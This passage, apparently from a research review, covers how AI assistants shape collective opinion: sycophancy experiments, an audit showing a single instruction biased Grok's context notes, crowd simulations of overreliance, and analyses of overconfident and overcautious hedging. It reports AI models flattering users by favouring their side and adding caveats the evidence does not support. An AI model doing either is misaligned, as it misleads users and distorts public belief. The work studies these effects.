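Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses xAI's Grok to add context to posts. They ran X's published instructions five times on each of 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, then used another AI to classify the 1,170 resulting claims. Grok's claims supported the post's position 35% of the time when the post favored abortion rights and more than half the time when it opposed them. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 24 percentage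 points, with a plausible range of 9 to 38.

One line in the instructions, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives", explained most of the difference. Without it, the audit found no statistically reliable bias. The conference abstract of *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* describes such biases as easy to control through a model's instructions. A company could presumably change how much an assistant hedges in the same way, for all its users at once, although the audit didn't test hedging. The audit shows that a single instruction can have this effect, but its sample was too small and limited to one issue to show how common such effects are.

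### Whether people see one another checking

A crowd can recover from a shared error if enough members check the answer. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who repeatedly choose whether to solve a problem alone, accept an AI's answer, or check that answer. They learn from their own results and each other's how much to trust the AI.

When people learned from others' results, their trust in the AI became more similar, but average trust and overreliance didn't change. Average trust did change when influential people shared their beliefs directly. Highly trusting influencers raised it slightly, and careful ones lowered it by more.

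People's behavior changed far more when they could see others accepting answers unchecked and became more inclined to do the same. With a weak AI and hard problems, the share of choices that involved checking fell from 29% to 0.2% as this social influence grew stronger. Making the checks visible instead reversed the decline, and when the influence of seeing them was strong enough, everyone checked. Making it easier to check raised the rate only from 4% to 12%.

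Biswas assumed the social pull when building the model, so these numbers don't measure how strong it is among real users. The simulation also held the AI's quality constant. It still suggests a practical experiment in which an assistant could show how many readers opened the sources behind an answer, and researchers could measure whether more people then check.

### Varying the advice

If the problem is that everyone receives the same error, one remedy is to give people advice whose errors differ. Lu and colleagues simulated a crowd of 60 in which some people gave the AI too little weight and others too much. When everyone saw the same label from an AI that was right 85% of the time, the crowd reached the right answer 85% of the time. When each person saw an independent label of the same quality, the crowd was right 99% of the time. With an AI that was right 60% of the time, independent labels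 raised the crowd's accuracy from 77% to 88%.

They also tried calling in an expert whenever a crowd took a long time to settle, since crowds settle more slowly when the label is wrong. This worked poorly when some people trusted the AI too much, because they agreed quickly even when the label was wrong.

Existing products don't offer independent labels. Errors are correlated between assistants from different companies, so sending users to different ones would bring a smaller gain than independent labels would. Davis-Stober and colleagues show that the most useful member to add to a crowd is the one who differs most from the others, even if somewhat less accurate. This is another reason to ask a person instead of a second chatbot.

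Showing one reader several answers may also mislead them. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often advisers will visibly disagree even when nothing has gone wrong. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will dissent about 61% of the time. Readers may take this dissent as a sign that the question is unsettled, much as quoting a dissenter led readers to underestimate agreement among economists.

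*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who saw advice from three AI advisers usually became more accurate, even when the advisers disagreed. With five advisers, a four-to-one split still helped. A nearly even split undermined people's decisions, although such a split can be a good reason for doubt.

Another approach keeps people's judgments independent by collecting them before they see the AI's. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a method in which a person and an AI decide separately. Their decision stands if they agree, and a majority vote resolves disagreements. This suits organizations such as hospitals, which can require a doctor to record an opinion first. However, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) notes that when the AI is much more accurate than the person, readily accepting its advice can be more accurate than this method, even for someone who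 is bad at spotting its mistakes.

None of these methods corrects a tone that all the advisers share, because averaging doesn't remove a bias common to all of them. Varying the tone at random would not be a good solution either. If assistants told some users that magnesium certainly helps people sleep and others that it probably doesn't, the public's average belief might move close to the evidence, but the answers would mislead almost everyone who asked.

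## Whether views converge after people use assistants

In the crowd models, opinions converge because everyone moves toward the same answer. Real assistants adapt to the user and tend to take the user's side, which could push people apart. Two large experiments published in 2026 measured the effect. In one, people's decisions moved closer together. In the other, which concerned political proposals, the spread of opinion did not shrink and may have grown slightly.

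### Decisions moved closer together

John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann ran the first experiment, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in March 2026 with about 1,500 American adults. Each person made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest savings, and whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices. They first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions right away and others after discussing them for about three minutes with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. One version of the chatbot behaved much like ChatGPT, while the other had instructions to help people feel confident in their initial leaning.

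Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favored the person's side. Conlon and Schwardmann then compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without AI, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. With the ordinary chatbot, the gap was about a fifth smaller.

| Chatbot | Considerations favoring the person's side | Change in the gap, in standard deviations |
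|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic | 77% | −0.03 (could be chance) |

The two sides moved toward each other by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but in most of them the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

People also became more confident that they had made the best choice. On tasks with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the added confidence was justified. The other tasks depended on people's own preferences, so nobody can check whether the added confidence was justified there. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked how sure people were that the right choice lay above or below a set threshold, such as half the money in the sharing task. On this measure, people who had leaned in opposite directions did not grow reliably further apart, even though they had become surer of their final choices.

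A narrower spread and greater confidence are what one would expect if a shared adviser were making the public too sure. But the experiment did not vary how certain the chatbot sounded, and few of the 30 decisions were contested questions in the usual sense.

Most specialists did not expect this narrowing. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. Only 10% predicted a narrowing at least as large as the observed 0.13 standard deviations on the measure used for this comparison. The survey had asked about sycophancy just beforehand, which may have made the researchers more pessimistic.

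### How flattering advice can narrow a gap

An assistant's answer can lean toward a user's view and still be less extreme than that view. Suppose the evidence supports a figure of 50, and two people start at 70 and 30. To please them, an assistant shifts its answer 10 points toward each person's view, giving 60 to the first and 40 to the second. If each person then moves a third of the way toward the answer, they end up at about 67 and 33, and the gap between them falls from 40 points to about 33.

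The gap shrinks more if users expect flattery. People who know to subtract 10 points will read both answers as 50 and end up 27 points apart. Now suppose the assistant shades its answers by 30 points, to 80 and 20, while users still subtract only 10. They read the answers as 70 and 30, which is what they already believed, so they don't move. In general, if G is the original gap, w the weight people give the answer, s the slant and e the slant they expect,

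new gap = (1 − w) × G + 2w × (s − e).

The gap between users' views narrows as long as the assistant's slant minus the slant users expect (s − e) is less than half the initial gap (G). Users who expected no slant from the more flattering assistant would end up 47 points apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann propose a similar explanation, in which users correct for the flattery they are used to. It fits their finding that the more sycophantic chatbot closed almost none of the gap. It also fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, although frequent users may differ in other ways.

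The chatbot's choice of arguments seems to have mattered more than its manner. The share of arguments on the user's side was a better predictor of how much the gap narrowed than expressions of agreement were, and flattery was the weakest predictor. The gap also narrowed more in conversations that contained more objective facts. These are only correlations, but they match the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which the AI lost most of its effect when it gave no evidence.

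Companies could still make their assistants more sycophantic. To see whether this is happening, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model favored the user's side, but about three-quarters did so less than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. This favoritism has not trended upward since 2024. Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful, so users may not want more sycophancy than they already get.

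Sycophancy may have stronger effects on more personal or political subjects. Conlon and Schwardmann report that in research by Rathje and colleagues (2025) on four highly polarized political issues, standard models had no effect on attitudes, but models made deliberately sycophantic or anti-sycophantic sometimes shifted them. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people were less willing to repair a past conflict after talking to a sycophantic AI than after talking to an anti-sycophantic one. That experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the sycophantic AI made people less willing or the anti-sycophantic AI made them more willing.

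In a classic reasoning task, Batista and Griffiths (2026) found that using AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. However, Luettgau and colleagues found that instructing GPT-4o to be sycophantic had no detectable effect on what people learned about politics. Together, these results suggest that sycophancy pushes people toward their existing views but that, at its current level, the information in an answer often outweighs it.

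### Political opinions kept their spread

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the influence of chatbots with that of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups and questions competing experts. The organizers record participants' opinions before and after. The study used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as climate, taxes, voting rules and the design of chatbots.

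They recruited 4,088 Americans, who rated some of these proposals from 0 to 10, talked to one of six AI models, and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed the proposals for about ten minutes on average. The rest, chosen at random, talked about travel.

About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, but the travel group showed no such pattern. The effects on disagreement were different.

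| Change, in points on the 0–10 scale | Deliberative polls | AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.10 to +0.11 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The rise in spread was small and not reliably different from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). The change in the partisan gap could easily have been chance. The firmer conclusion is that talking to an AI did not bring people's views closer together the way talking to other citizens had.

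Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot is more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear. They did not test this explanation. Another possible reason is that everyone in a deliberative poll reads the same briefing and hears other people's objections, while each chatbot user steers a private conversation toward their own concerns.

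The six models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, had similar effects on opinion. This supports the idea that assistants from different companies influence the public in the same direction. The experiment measured people's beliefs, while most of the evidence on similarity compares only the models' answers. But with 12 topics, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

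Participants' impressions of the models varied much more than the models' effects on their opinions. They rated DeepSeek V3.1 as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities, but both models changed their opinions by about the same amount. How much people like a conversation therefore doesn't seem to predict well how much it influences them.

### How both results can hold

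The experiments measured different things. Conlon and Schwardmann looked at the gap between two camps, while Hewitt and colleagues looked at the spread of the whole group, which also depends on how much people within each camp disagree. For two camps of equal size,

total variance = average variance within the camps + (gap/2)².

Conversations with an assistant can bring two camps closer together while opinion as a whole becomes more spread out. Suppose two equally sized camps average 3 and 7 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2 inside each. The total variance is 4 + 4 = 8, so the overall standard deviation is 2.83. The conversations then narrow the gap between the averages by a fifth, from 4 points to 3.2. But people in the same camp ask about different things and hear different arguments, so the standard deviation inside each camp grows to 2.5. The total variance becomes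 6.25 + 2.56 = 8.81, and the overall standard deviation rises to 2.97.

The topics also differed. Most of the 30 decisions were unfamiliar and had no party line, so one overlooked consideration could move people on either side. Many people already know the main arguments about taxes or climate policy and have a party loyalty to maintain. Conlon and Schwardmann found no reliable difference between moral and nonmoral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer, which counts somewhat against this explanation. However, none of their tasks involved a current partisan dispute, and they accept that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's choices when a topic is tied to identity.

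The rise in spread could also be due to chance. If so, the results would mean that assistants narrow differences on decisions people have hardly thought about and leave entrenched political disagreements largely unchanged. That would fit the evidence that an AI's tone affects people more when their initial belief is weak.

### Forecasters who could ignore the models

Both experiments required people to talk to a chatbot, whereas the Metaculus forecasters in Spiro's study could choose whether to use one. Spiro detected no AI influence among them, but the estimate leaves room for a small effect. If a model's forecast was 20 points above the crowd's, the best estimate is that AI moved the crowd half a point toward the model. The data are compatible with anything from half a point away from the model to 1.5 points toward it. Spiro calculates that detecting an effect of the estimated size would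 take about 500 questions, nearly three times as many as the study had.

The variance of the forecasts did not change after ChatGPT's release either. But Spiro compared the crowd's forecasts across questions, so the result doesn't show whether individual forecasters came to agree more on the same question. Each crowd forecast is also a median, which would barely move if only a minority of forecasters copied an AI.

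A further test compared forecasters' errors with the models' errors by topic. If forecasters were absorbing the models' errors, the two should have become more alike after ChatGPT's release. Instead, the correlation between them fell from 0.87 before the release to −0.28 afterward. On technology questions, forecasters went from overestimating the chance of "yes" by 25 points, almost exactly as the models did, to underestimating it by 8. But the later period included only 60 questions in five topics, so a change this large could easily have been chance.

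The early resemblance led Spiro to a different concern, that models repeat people's mistakes back to them with apparent authority. Someone with a mistaken view might reconsider after meeting a colleague who disagrees, but an assistant that shares the mistake gives them no reason to. People could then become surer of their views while the average and spread of opinion stayed the same. Spiro's tests could not detect this, because they used people's forecasts but not their confidence in them.

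### Narrower writing

The evidence that assistants make people's writing alike is more direct. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review research on homogenization, a narrowing of the range of views or expressions in a population. They report that style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing, and link this to AI use. They also describe an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2025) in which Indian participants wrote about subjects such as food. With AI suggestions, their essays became more like those of Americans and lost details such as local rituals. In another study by Anderson and colleagues (2024), people produced more ideas with ChatGPT, but the ideas were less varied.

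People whose writing becomes more similar may still disagree, because an assistant can polish opposite arguments into the same style. In the most relevant experiment in the review, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write with an assistant designed to present social media in either a good or a bad light. Participants adopted the assistant's framing, and their answers to a later survey shifted in the same direction. This shows that help with writing can change opinions, but ordinary assistants seldom have such a deliberate slant.

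Sourati and colleagues attribute the narrowing partly to the way language models predict the next word, which favors common expressions over rare ones. The common expressions in the training text come disproportionately from wealthy, English-speaking countries. On this account, assistants draw people toward a center that is skewed toward those countries.

### A pull toward expert opinion

Some writers argue that assistants draw people toward moderate views that are closer to those of experts, and they welcome this effect. The philosopher Dan Williams made this argument in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" in March 2026, and the *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch made it later that month in "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite".

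According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Williams argues that social media helped populists by exposing voters to views that established media had kept out and by making it easier to organize around them. He thinks assistants have the opposite effect because they favor expert consensus. He builds on Matthews's argument in *Pro-social media* that some communication technologies make people's views of reality diverge, while others make them converge. Matthews puts language models in the second group because companies train them on very similar text. The models also tend to give the same account of reality even when a user doesn't want to hear it.

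Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes Burn-Murdoch comparing assistants with radio and television. Elites and experts dominated broadcasting because it was expensive, whereas the printing press and TikTok let in more voices and more radical ones. He supports the argument with data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey.

The polling experiment partly supports this position, since conversations with AI moved average opinion in much the same direction as informed discussion had. But average opinion can move without people coming to agree. Hewitt and colleagues found roughly this, with partisan gaps unchanged. Williams calls his own thesis "highly speculative", according to Hvylya.

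Critics object to both the evidence and the idea of a center. UnHerd (2026) calls Burn-Murdoch's analysis "at best, questionable" as social science. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, complains that he offers no evidence that social media is populist and questions what "moderate" and "consensus" mean and who controls them.

According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), six chatbots supported a policy about 70% of the time when the question presented it as already in force, but about 34% of the time when it presented the same trade-off as new. An assistant with this tendency could tell users in two countries with opposite drug laws that their own country's laws are sensible. Users in each country would then move toward the position set by existing law, whatever the evidence about drugs.

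Agreement can also do harm. Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, warns that a consensus produced by AI could become a new kind of groupthink. Experts are sometimes wrong, and dissenters are often the first to point out the error. According to Hvylya, Williams also discusses expert error and a possible loss of diversity in how people think. An assistant's wording matters because a user who learns that most researchers hold a view, and why some do not, can move toward the majority and still recognize good evidence against it later.

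Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, argues that AI will instead reduce experts' intellectual authority. His example is the French scientist Didier Raoult, who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 with unqualified confidence and treated his credentials as an answer to his critics. Page's view is compatible with Williams's, because a patient with an assistant may be less willing to take one overconfident doctor's word and more likely to accept what doctors in general think.

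Language Log also cites a 2025 article on "AI psychosis" as evidence against Burn-Murdoch's argument. Average effects can hide such cases. If an agreeable chatbot led one user in a thousand into a delusion, an experiment with 1,500 participants would include only one or two such cases, and the averages would barely change. At the same rate, there would be a million cases among a billion users.

A third position is that assistants will change public opinion very little. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to follow little political news, and that lasting, large-scale changes in opinion will remain hard to achieve. On this view, AI is more likely to reinforce people's habits than to transform how they understand politics. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly distinguishes an AI's ability to persuade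 someone in conversation from its influence on the world, which may be harder to achieve.

This skepticism is well founded for deliberate political persuasion, which has to reach people who aren't looking for it. It applies less to questions people choose to ask, such as whether a supplement works, because they want an answer and often have no firm opinion or party loyalty.

### What one session cannot show about years of use

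Conlon and Schwardmann, like Hewitt and colleagues, measured people's views immediately after a short conversation, so their results don't show how much of the change lasts. The long-term effect depends on this. Suppose each conversation on a subject closes 21% of the remaining gap between two camps, about the share in the decision experiment. If the changes are permanent, ten conversations will leave 9% of the original gap. If half of the accumulated narrowing wears off before each new conversation, the gap will never fall below about 65% of its original size. If all of it wears off, there is no lasting effect.

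In the decision experiment, the narrowing was about as large in people's last five tasks as in their first five. But each task concerned a different decision, so this shows only that people kept responding to the chatbot, not what happens when someone returns to the same question for years. The conspiracy research by Costello and colleagues suggests that some changes last, although those conversations targeted one specific belief with detailed evidence. Sourati and colleagues also note a lack of studies that follow the effects of AI on thinking over time.

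Users may also learn to discount flattery, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest frequent users already do, or come to trust an assistant too much on disputed subjects because of its good record on easier ones. Outside an experiment, people choose which assistant to use and what to ask it, so those who want agreement may settle on a product that gives it. The assistants will change over the same years, along with the websites and newspapers they draw on.

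The firmness of people's opinions is the hardest property to track. Asking people how certain they feel, as the decision experiment did, does not show how readily they would change their minds. Researchers could test this by giving new evidence to people who talked to an assistant weeks earlier and to people who never did, then comparing how far each group's opinions move. If the first group's opinions moved less, the conversations would have made them firmer.

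## Weighing too much hedging against too little

A developer who makes an assistant hedge more will soften some answers that were too confident and others that deserved their confidence. Whether the public ends up better informed depends on the kind of question, what people do with the answers, and whether the assistant hedges where it is likely to be wrong.

### What each error costs in accuracy

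Under the Brier score, giving a claim probability q when the evidence warrants p adds an excess loss of (p − q)² to the expected penalty.

The logarithmic score is a common alternative. It takes the probability a person gave to whatever turned out to be true, and the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that number. The excess loss is then

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

| Evidence warrants | Public believes | Error | Excess Brier loss | Excess logarithmic loss |
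|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.95 | Too sure | 0.0625 | 0.32 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | Too unsure | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | Too unsure | 0.0625 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | Too unsure | 0.152 | 0.46 |

If a claim warrants 70% confidence, believing it at 95% or at 45% adds the same expected penalty on the Brier score, compared with believing it at 70%, because both are off by 25 points. On the logarithmic score, the overconfident belief adds about two and a half times as much. Such claims are false 30% of the time, and the penalty is then 3.0 for the person at 95% and 0.6 for the person at 45%.

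Even so, doubting a settled claim produces the largest loss in the table on both scores. Someone who believed that claim at 99.9% instead of 99% would lose almost nothing (0.00008 and 0.014). So if the evidence does warrant 99%, nearly all the risk on settled matters comes from hedging too much. On unsettled matters, an assistant can do real damage by hedging too much or too little, and more by hedging too little if the logarithmic score is the right measure.

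These figures treat the public as one person. When beliefs differ, the average excess Brier loss is

(average belief − p)² + variance of beliefs.

If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, and half the public puts that chance at 95% and the other half at 45%, the average belief is exactly right, but the average loss is still 0.0625. A survey that reported only the average belief would miss this loss.

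### When a change in belief changes a decision

An inaccurate belief often does no practical harm. Suppose the chance of a flood, given the evidence, is 70%, and a barrier would prevent $1,000 of damage. The barrier is worth buying if the chance of a flood is higher than the barrier's price divided by $1,000. At $600 the threshold is 60%, so a homeowner who thinks the chance is 95% rightly buys it, while one who thinks it is 50% doesn't and loses $100 on average. At $800 the threshold is 80%, so the first homeowner still buys the barrier but now loses $100 on average, and the second is right not to buy it.

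In general, a wrong belief causes a loss only when it and the right belief fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If thresholds range evenly from 0 to 100%, the average loss is half of (p − q)² times the damage at stake, which is about $31 for the overconfident homeowner and $20 for the doubtful one. The Brier score is therefore a sensible guide when people face many different choices. The logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 100%, which apply to choices such as whether to take a cheap precaution against a rare disaster.

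An adviser that many people share can push many of them across the same threshold at once. If people's confidence that a vaccine is safe were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and everyone's fell by 2.5 percentage points, about 2.5% of people would drop below any given threshold for getting vaccinated, or 2.5 million in a population of 100 million. If most people started just above the threshold, the same shift could change most of their decisions.

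### Harms of sounding too sure

False certainty also gives people less reason to seek new evidence. Someone who thinks that trials have settled whether magnesium helps people sleep has little reason to read about a new trial, and officials who think so have little reason to fund one.

A mistaken belief also takes longer to correct when it is held more confidently. Suppose magnesium doesn't work, and each new study reports a result that is twice as likely if magnesium doesn't work as if it does. A person who starts out 70% sure that it works will fall below 50% after two such studies, but a person who starts out 95% sure needs five, and large trials can take years.

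When a confident answer fails, people may stop trusting confident answers that are well supported. In the experiments by Vullioud and colleagues, confident human advisers lost more trust than hesitant ones after giving bad advice. Users rarely discover an assistant's mistakes, so the loss of trust could come late and suddenly, after one widely reported failure.

Strong wording has not reliably meant that an AI model's answer was correct. Rathi and colleagues found that about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to exam questions were wrong. The Llama 3.1 models' strongly worded answers were no more accurate than their weakly worded ones.

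### Harms of sounding too unsure

Doubt about a settled matter delays decisions that people could already make well. A smoker who would quit if he were 80% sure that smoking causes cancer will keep smoking if an assistant leaves him at 60%. Waiting makes sense when it does little harm and better evidence is on its way, but the smoker is harming himself while he waits, and the question is already settled.

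Frequent hedging also makes each hedge less useful. If an assistant that is right 90% of the time hedges 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, a hedged answer has a 47% chance of being wrong, and the reader should check it. If it instead hedges 80% of its answers whether they are right or wrong, a hedged answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the same as an unhedged one. Readers would be right to ignore such hedges, but they would then miss the warnings on the wrong answers.

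Some current models seem to have moved in this direction. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. They then counted the qualifications that nothing in the source paragraph supported. In paragraphs analyzing results, the originals contained 0.04 of these per 100 words. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 raised the rate to 0.47 and GPT-6 Astra to 1.30, while Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro added hardly any.

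GPT-6 Astra also retracted about 8% of the authors' claims, which the other models almost never did. Two doctoral students checked its rewrites against the full papers and found that most of these retractions corrected overstatements, but most of the qualifications it added were redundant.

The number of unsupported qualifications depended heavily on the request. None of the models added any when asked only to polish the text. When asked for scientific accuracy, with no mention of reviewers, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many as when asked for text that would survive review. In a small test, human readers found rewrites that addressed reviewers' concerns harder to read, while AI reviewers scored them higher. If developers train models using AI graders that score text in a similar way, they could reward caveats that readers don't want. Revising a paper is a different task from answering the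 public, so the tendency the study found may or may not appear in everyday answers. The study does show that models from different companies can differ sharply in how much they hedge.

### Doubt as a product

Some organizations want the public to stay unsure. NYU's *Merchants of Doubt*, a review of the book of the same name by historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, recounts how the tobacco industry hired a public relations firm to challenge the evidence that smoking kills. According to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*, the heads of most major American cigarette makers agreed on this approach after meeting at a New York hotel in December 1953. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson stated the aim in a 1969 internal proposal: "Doubt is our product." The proposal called doubt the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind and a means of "establishing a controversy".

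The strategy could work without proof that cigarettes were safe. If people thought scientists were still undecided, many would put off quitting and legislators would put off regulating. Oreskes and Conway trace similar campaigns over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

An assistant that hedges whenever a topic is controversial would help such campaigns without anyone paying for it. The campaign creates the controversy, and the assistant treats it as a reason for doubt. This is worse than ordinary false balance because the people who benefit from the hedging can deliberately create more of the controversy that triggers it.

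Assistants should judge doubts by their content rather than dismiss the doubters. Industry-funded critics are sometimes right, and it is easy to accuse honest dissenters of "manufacturing doubt." An assistant can explain what evidence the critics offer, whether independent researchers find it convincing, and who paid for it.

Some evidence suggests that models resist pressure from skeptical users. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models on scientific topics and reports that none retreated into false balance when the user voiced skepticism about science. Llama asserted the scientific consensus nearly three times as often as before, and Qwen did so moderately more often while softening its tone. This is reassuring for settled science, but if a model also becomes more assertive when a user has good grounds for skepticism, it could sound too certain on unsettled questions.

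### A forecaster that overstated the chance of rain

The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, used to hedge too much on dry days by overstating small chances of rain, a habit known as wet bias. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared its forecasts with the weather at 42 locations over 14 months. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. In effect, the channel gave an 80% chance of a dry day when the record justified about 95%. Its near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

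The usual explanation is that the channel did this on purpose. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) reproduces part of an article by the statistician Nate Silver. In it, Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, said that with unbiased forecasts "we'd probably be in trouble". Viewers blame the forecaster for unexpected rain but don't mind unexpected sunshine.

Bickel and Kim, who had worked closely with Rose, gave a more technical explanation. The channel's forecasters changed the description of the weather rather than the probability itself, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then adjusted the numbers to fit. The software appeared to treat every chance below 30% as roughly the same "dry" forecast. Both explanations could be true, but the measurements alone don't prove intent.

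There is stronger evidence that another habit was intentional. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) reports that the channel avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed viewers would take this to mean that it didn't know. Rain fell in only about 22% of the forecast periods, so a 50% forecast would have meant that rain was more than twice as likely as usual. The paper concludes that the policy made the forecasts worse.

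Meanwhile, the wet bias had shrunk in the warm months, when it had been largest. Next-day forecasts for those months averaged 6.4 points too high in the first study and 0.6 in the second.

Overstating the chance of rain protects someone planning a picnic but harms a gardener who skips watering because rain seems likely. Bickel and colleagues discuss a 70% forecast that was followed by rain 84% of the time, a difference that they say may not matter for a picnic but might lead an electricity company to plan differently. A forecaster with millions of viewers can't know how likely rain must be before each of them would change their plans. An accurate probability lets viewers apply their own thresholds instead of having the forecaster's guess applied to all of them.

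AI companies have a similar incentive to err on the side of caution, and their users are less able to correct for it than television viewers, who could check forecasts against the weather every day and learn to discount a 20% forecast.

### When no probability is correct

None of these calculations apply to a dispute about values, such as assisted dying, because there is no agreed p. An assistant can decline to take sides, but that may not be neutral.

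Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that taking no position implicitly favors whichever side is already stronger, and that even a moderate view is a political position. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the assistant replies that the current share is 30%, the user may take this as an endorsement of 30%. Refusing outright to answer treats both sides alike but can leave a minority group without information about its rights. Presenting every reasonable view gives users more information, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and the answers get long.

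The argument shows that perfect neutrality is impossible, but it doesn't follow that an assistant should pick a side. Fisher and colleagues accept that some answers are closer to neutral than others. Declining may slightly favor existing law, but an assistant with a billion users would influence the outcome far more by campaigning against that law.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how close an answer comes to neutrality. Among the answers that can't gain approval from one side without losing it from the other, the most neutral is the one with the most equal approval from both sides. The researchers collected 1,600 answers to questions about 20 divisive American issues, such as abortion and gun control, and had 7,434 people rate them.

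The answers that most often met this standard gave one short paragraph to each side and a closing sentence acknowledging the tradeoffs. Approval of these answers differed between the two sides by less than 5% on average. It was less than 10% lower than people's approval of answers written entirely from their own side's perspective, so an assistant loses little popularity by being balanced. The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval from liberals than from conservatives on average, while Grok's did not. A lean shared by the most popular assistants would not cancel out across their users.

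Approval measures how acceptable people find an answer, and a vague answer could please both sides. Approval is also the wrong test for a factual claim, since an answer about whether smoking causes cancer shouldn't depend on what smokers and cigarette makers approve of. Stray and colleagues chose questions such as whether to tax carbon over ones such as whether the climate is changing. Where an issue raises both kinds of question, as the death penalty does, the assistant can treat them separately.

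### Whether calibration is enough

For factual questions, the obvious proposal is that assistants should be calibrated. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that calibration must become a primary target in both testing and training. The White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) already points the same way, requiring language models bought by federal agencies to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Lawfare objects that this is hard to enforce because a model's answers vary at random. Any single answer is therefore weak evidence, but an auditor can still measure calibration across many answers.

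A more serious problem is that good average calibration can hide opposite errors. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic questions from a law school admission test but generally underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages.

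In another test, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years of the correct age. On the hardest version they were 34% confident, but the true chance was under 10%. Michael and colleagues note that people show the same pattern, and that the simplest explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. If an adviser's accuracy drops from 95% on easy questions to 55% on hard ones, but its confidence drops only from 90% to 75%, it is underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones.

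If assistants' wording follows this pattern, they will hedge too much on settled questions and too little on unsettled ones, the most damaging combination in the loss table. Exam questions are an imperfect stand-in for such questions, because a contested question may be hard for everybody, not just the model. Models marketed for reasoning also did much better on the lifespan test, with an average calibration error of 0.04 compared with 0.15 for the others.

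Other tests show the same cancellation. *Zuse* (2026), which describes a family of models for European languages, reports that calibration error was more than twice as high when measured separately for each source of questions as when the sources were pooled. The models were overconfident on general knowledge and underconfident on grammar. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026), overall calibration looked only moderately poor, but separating the inputs into regions revealed strong overconfidence in some and strong underconfidence in others.

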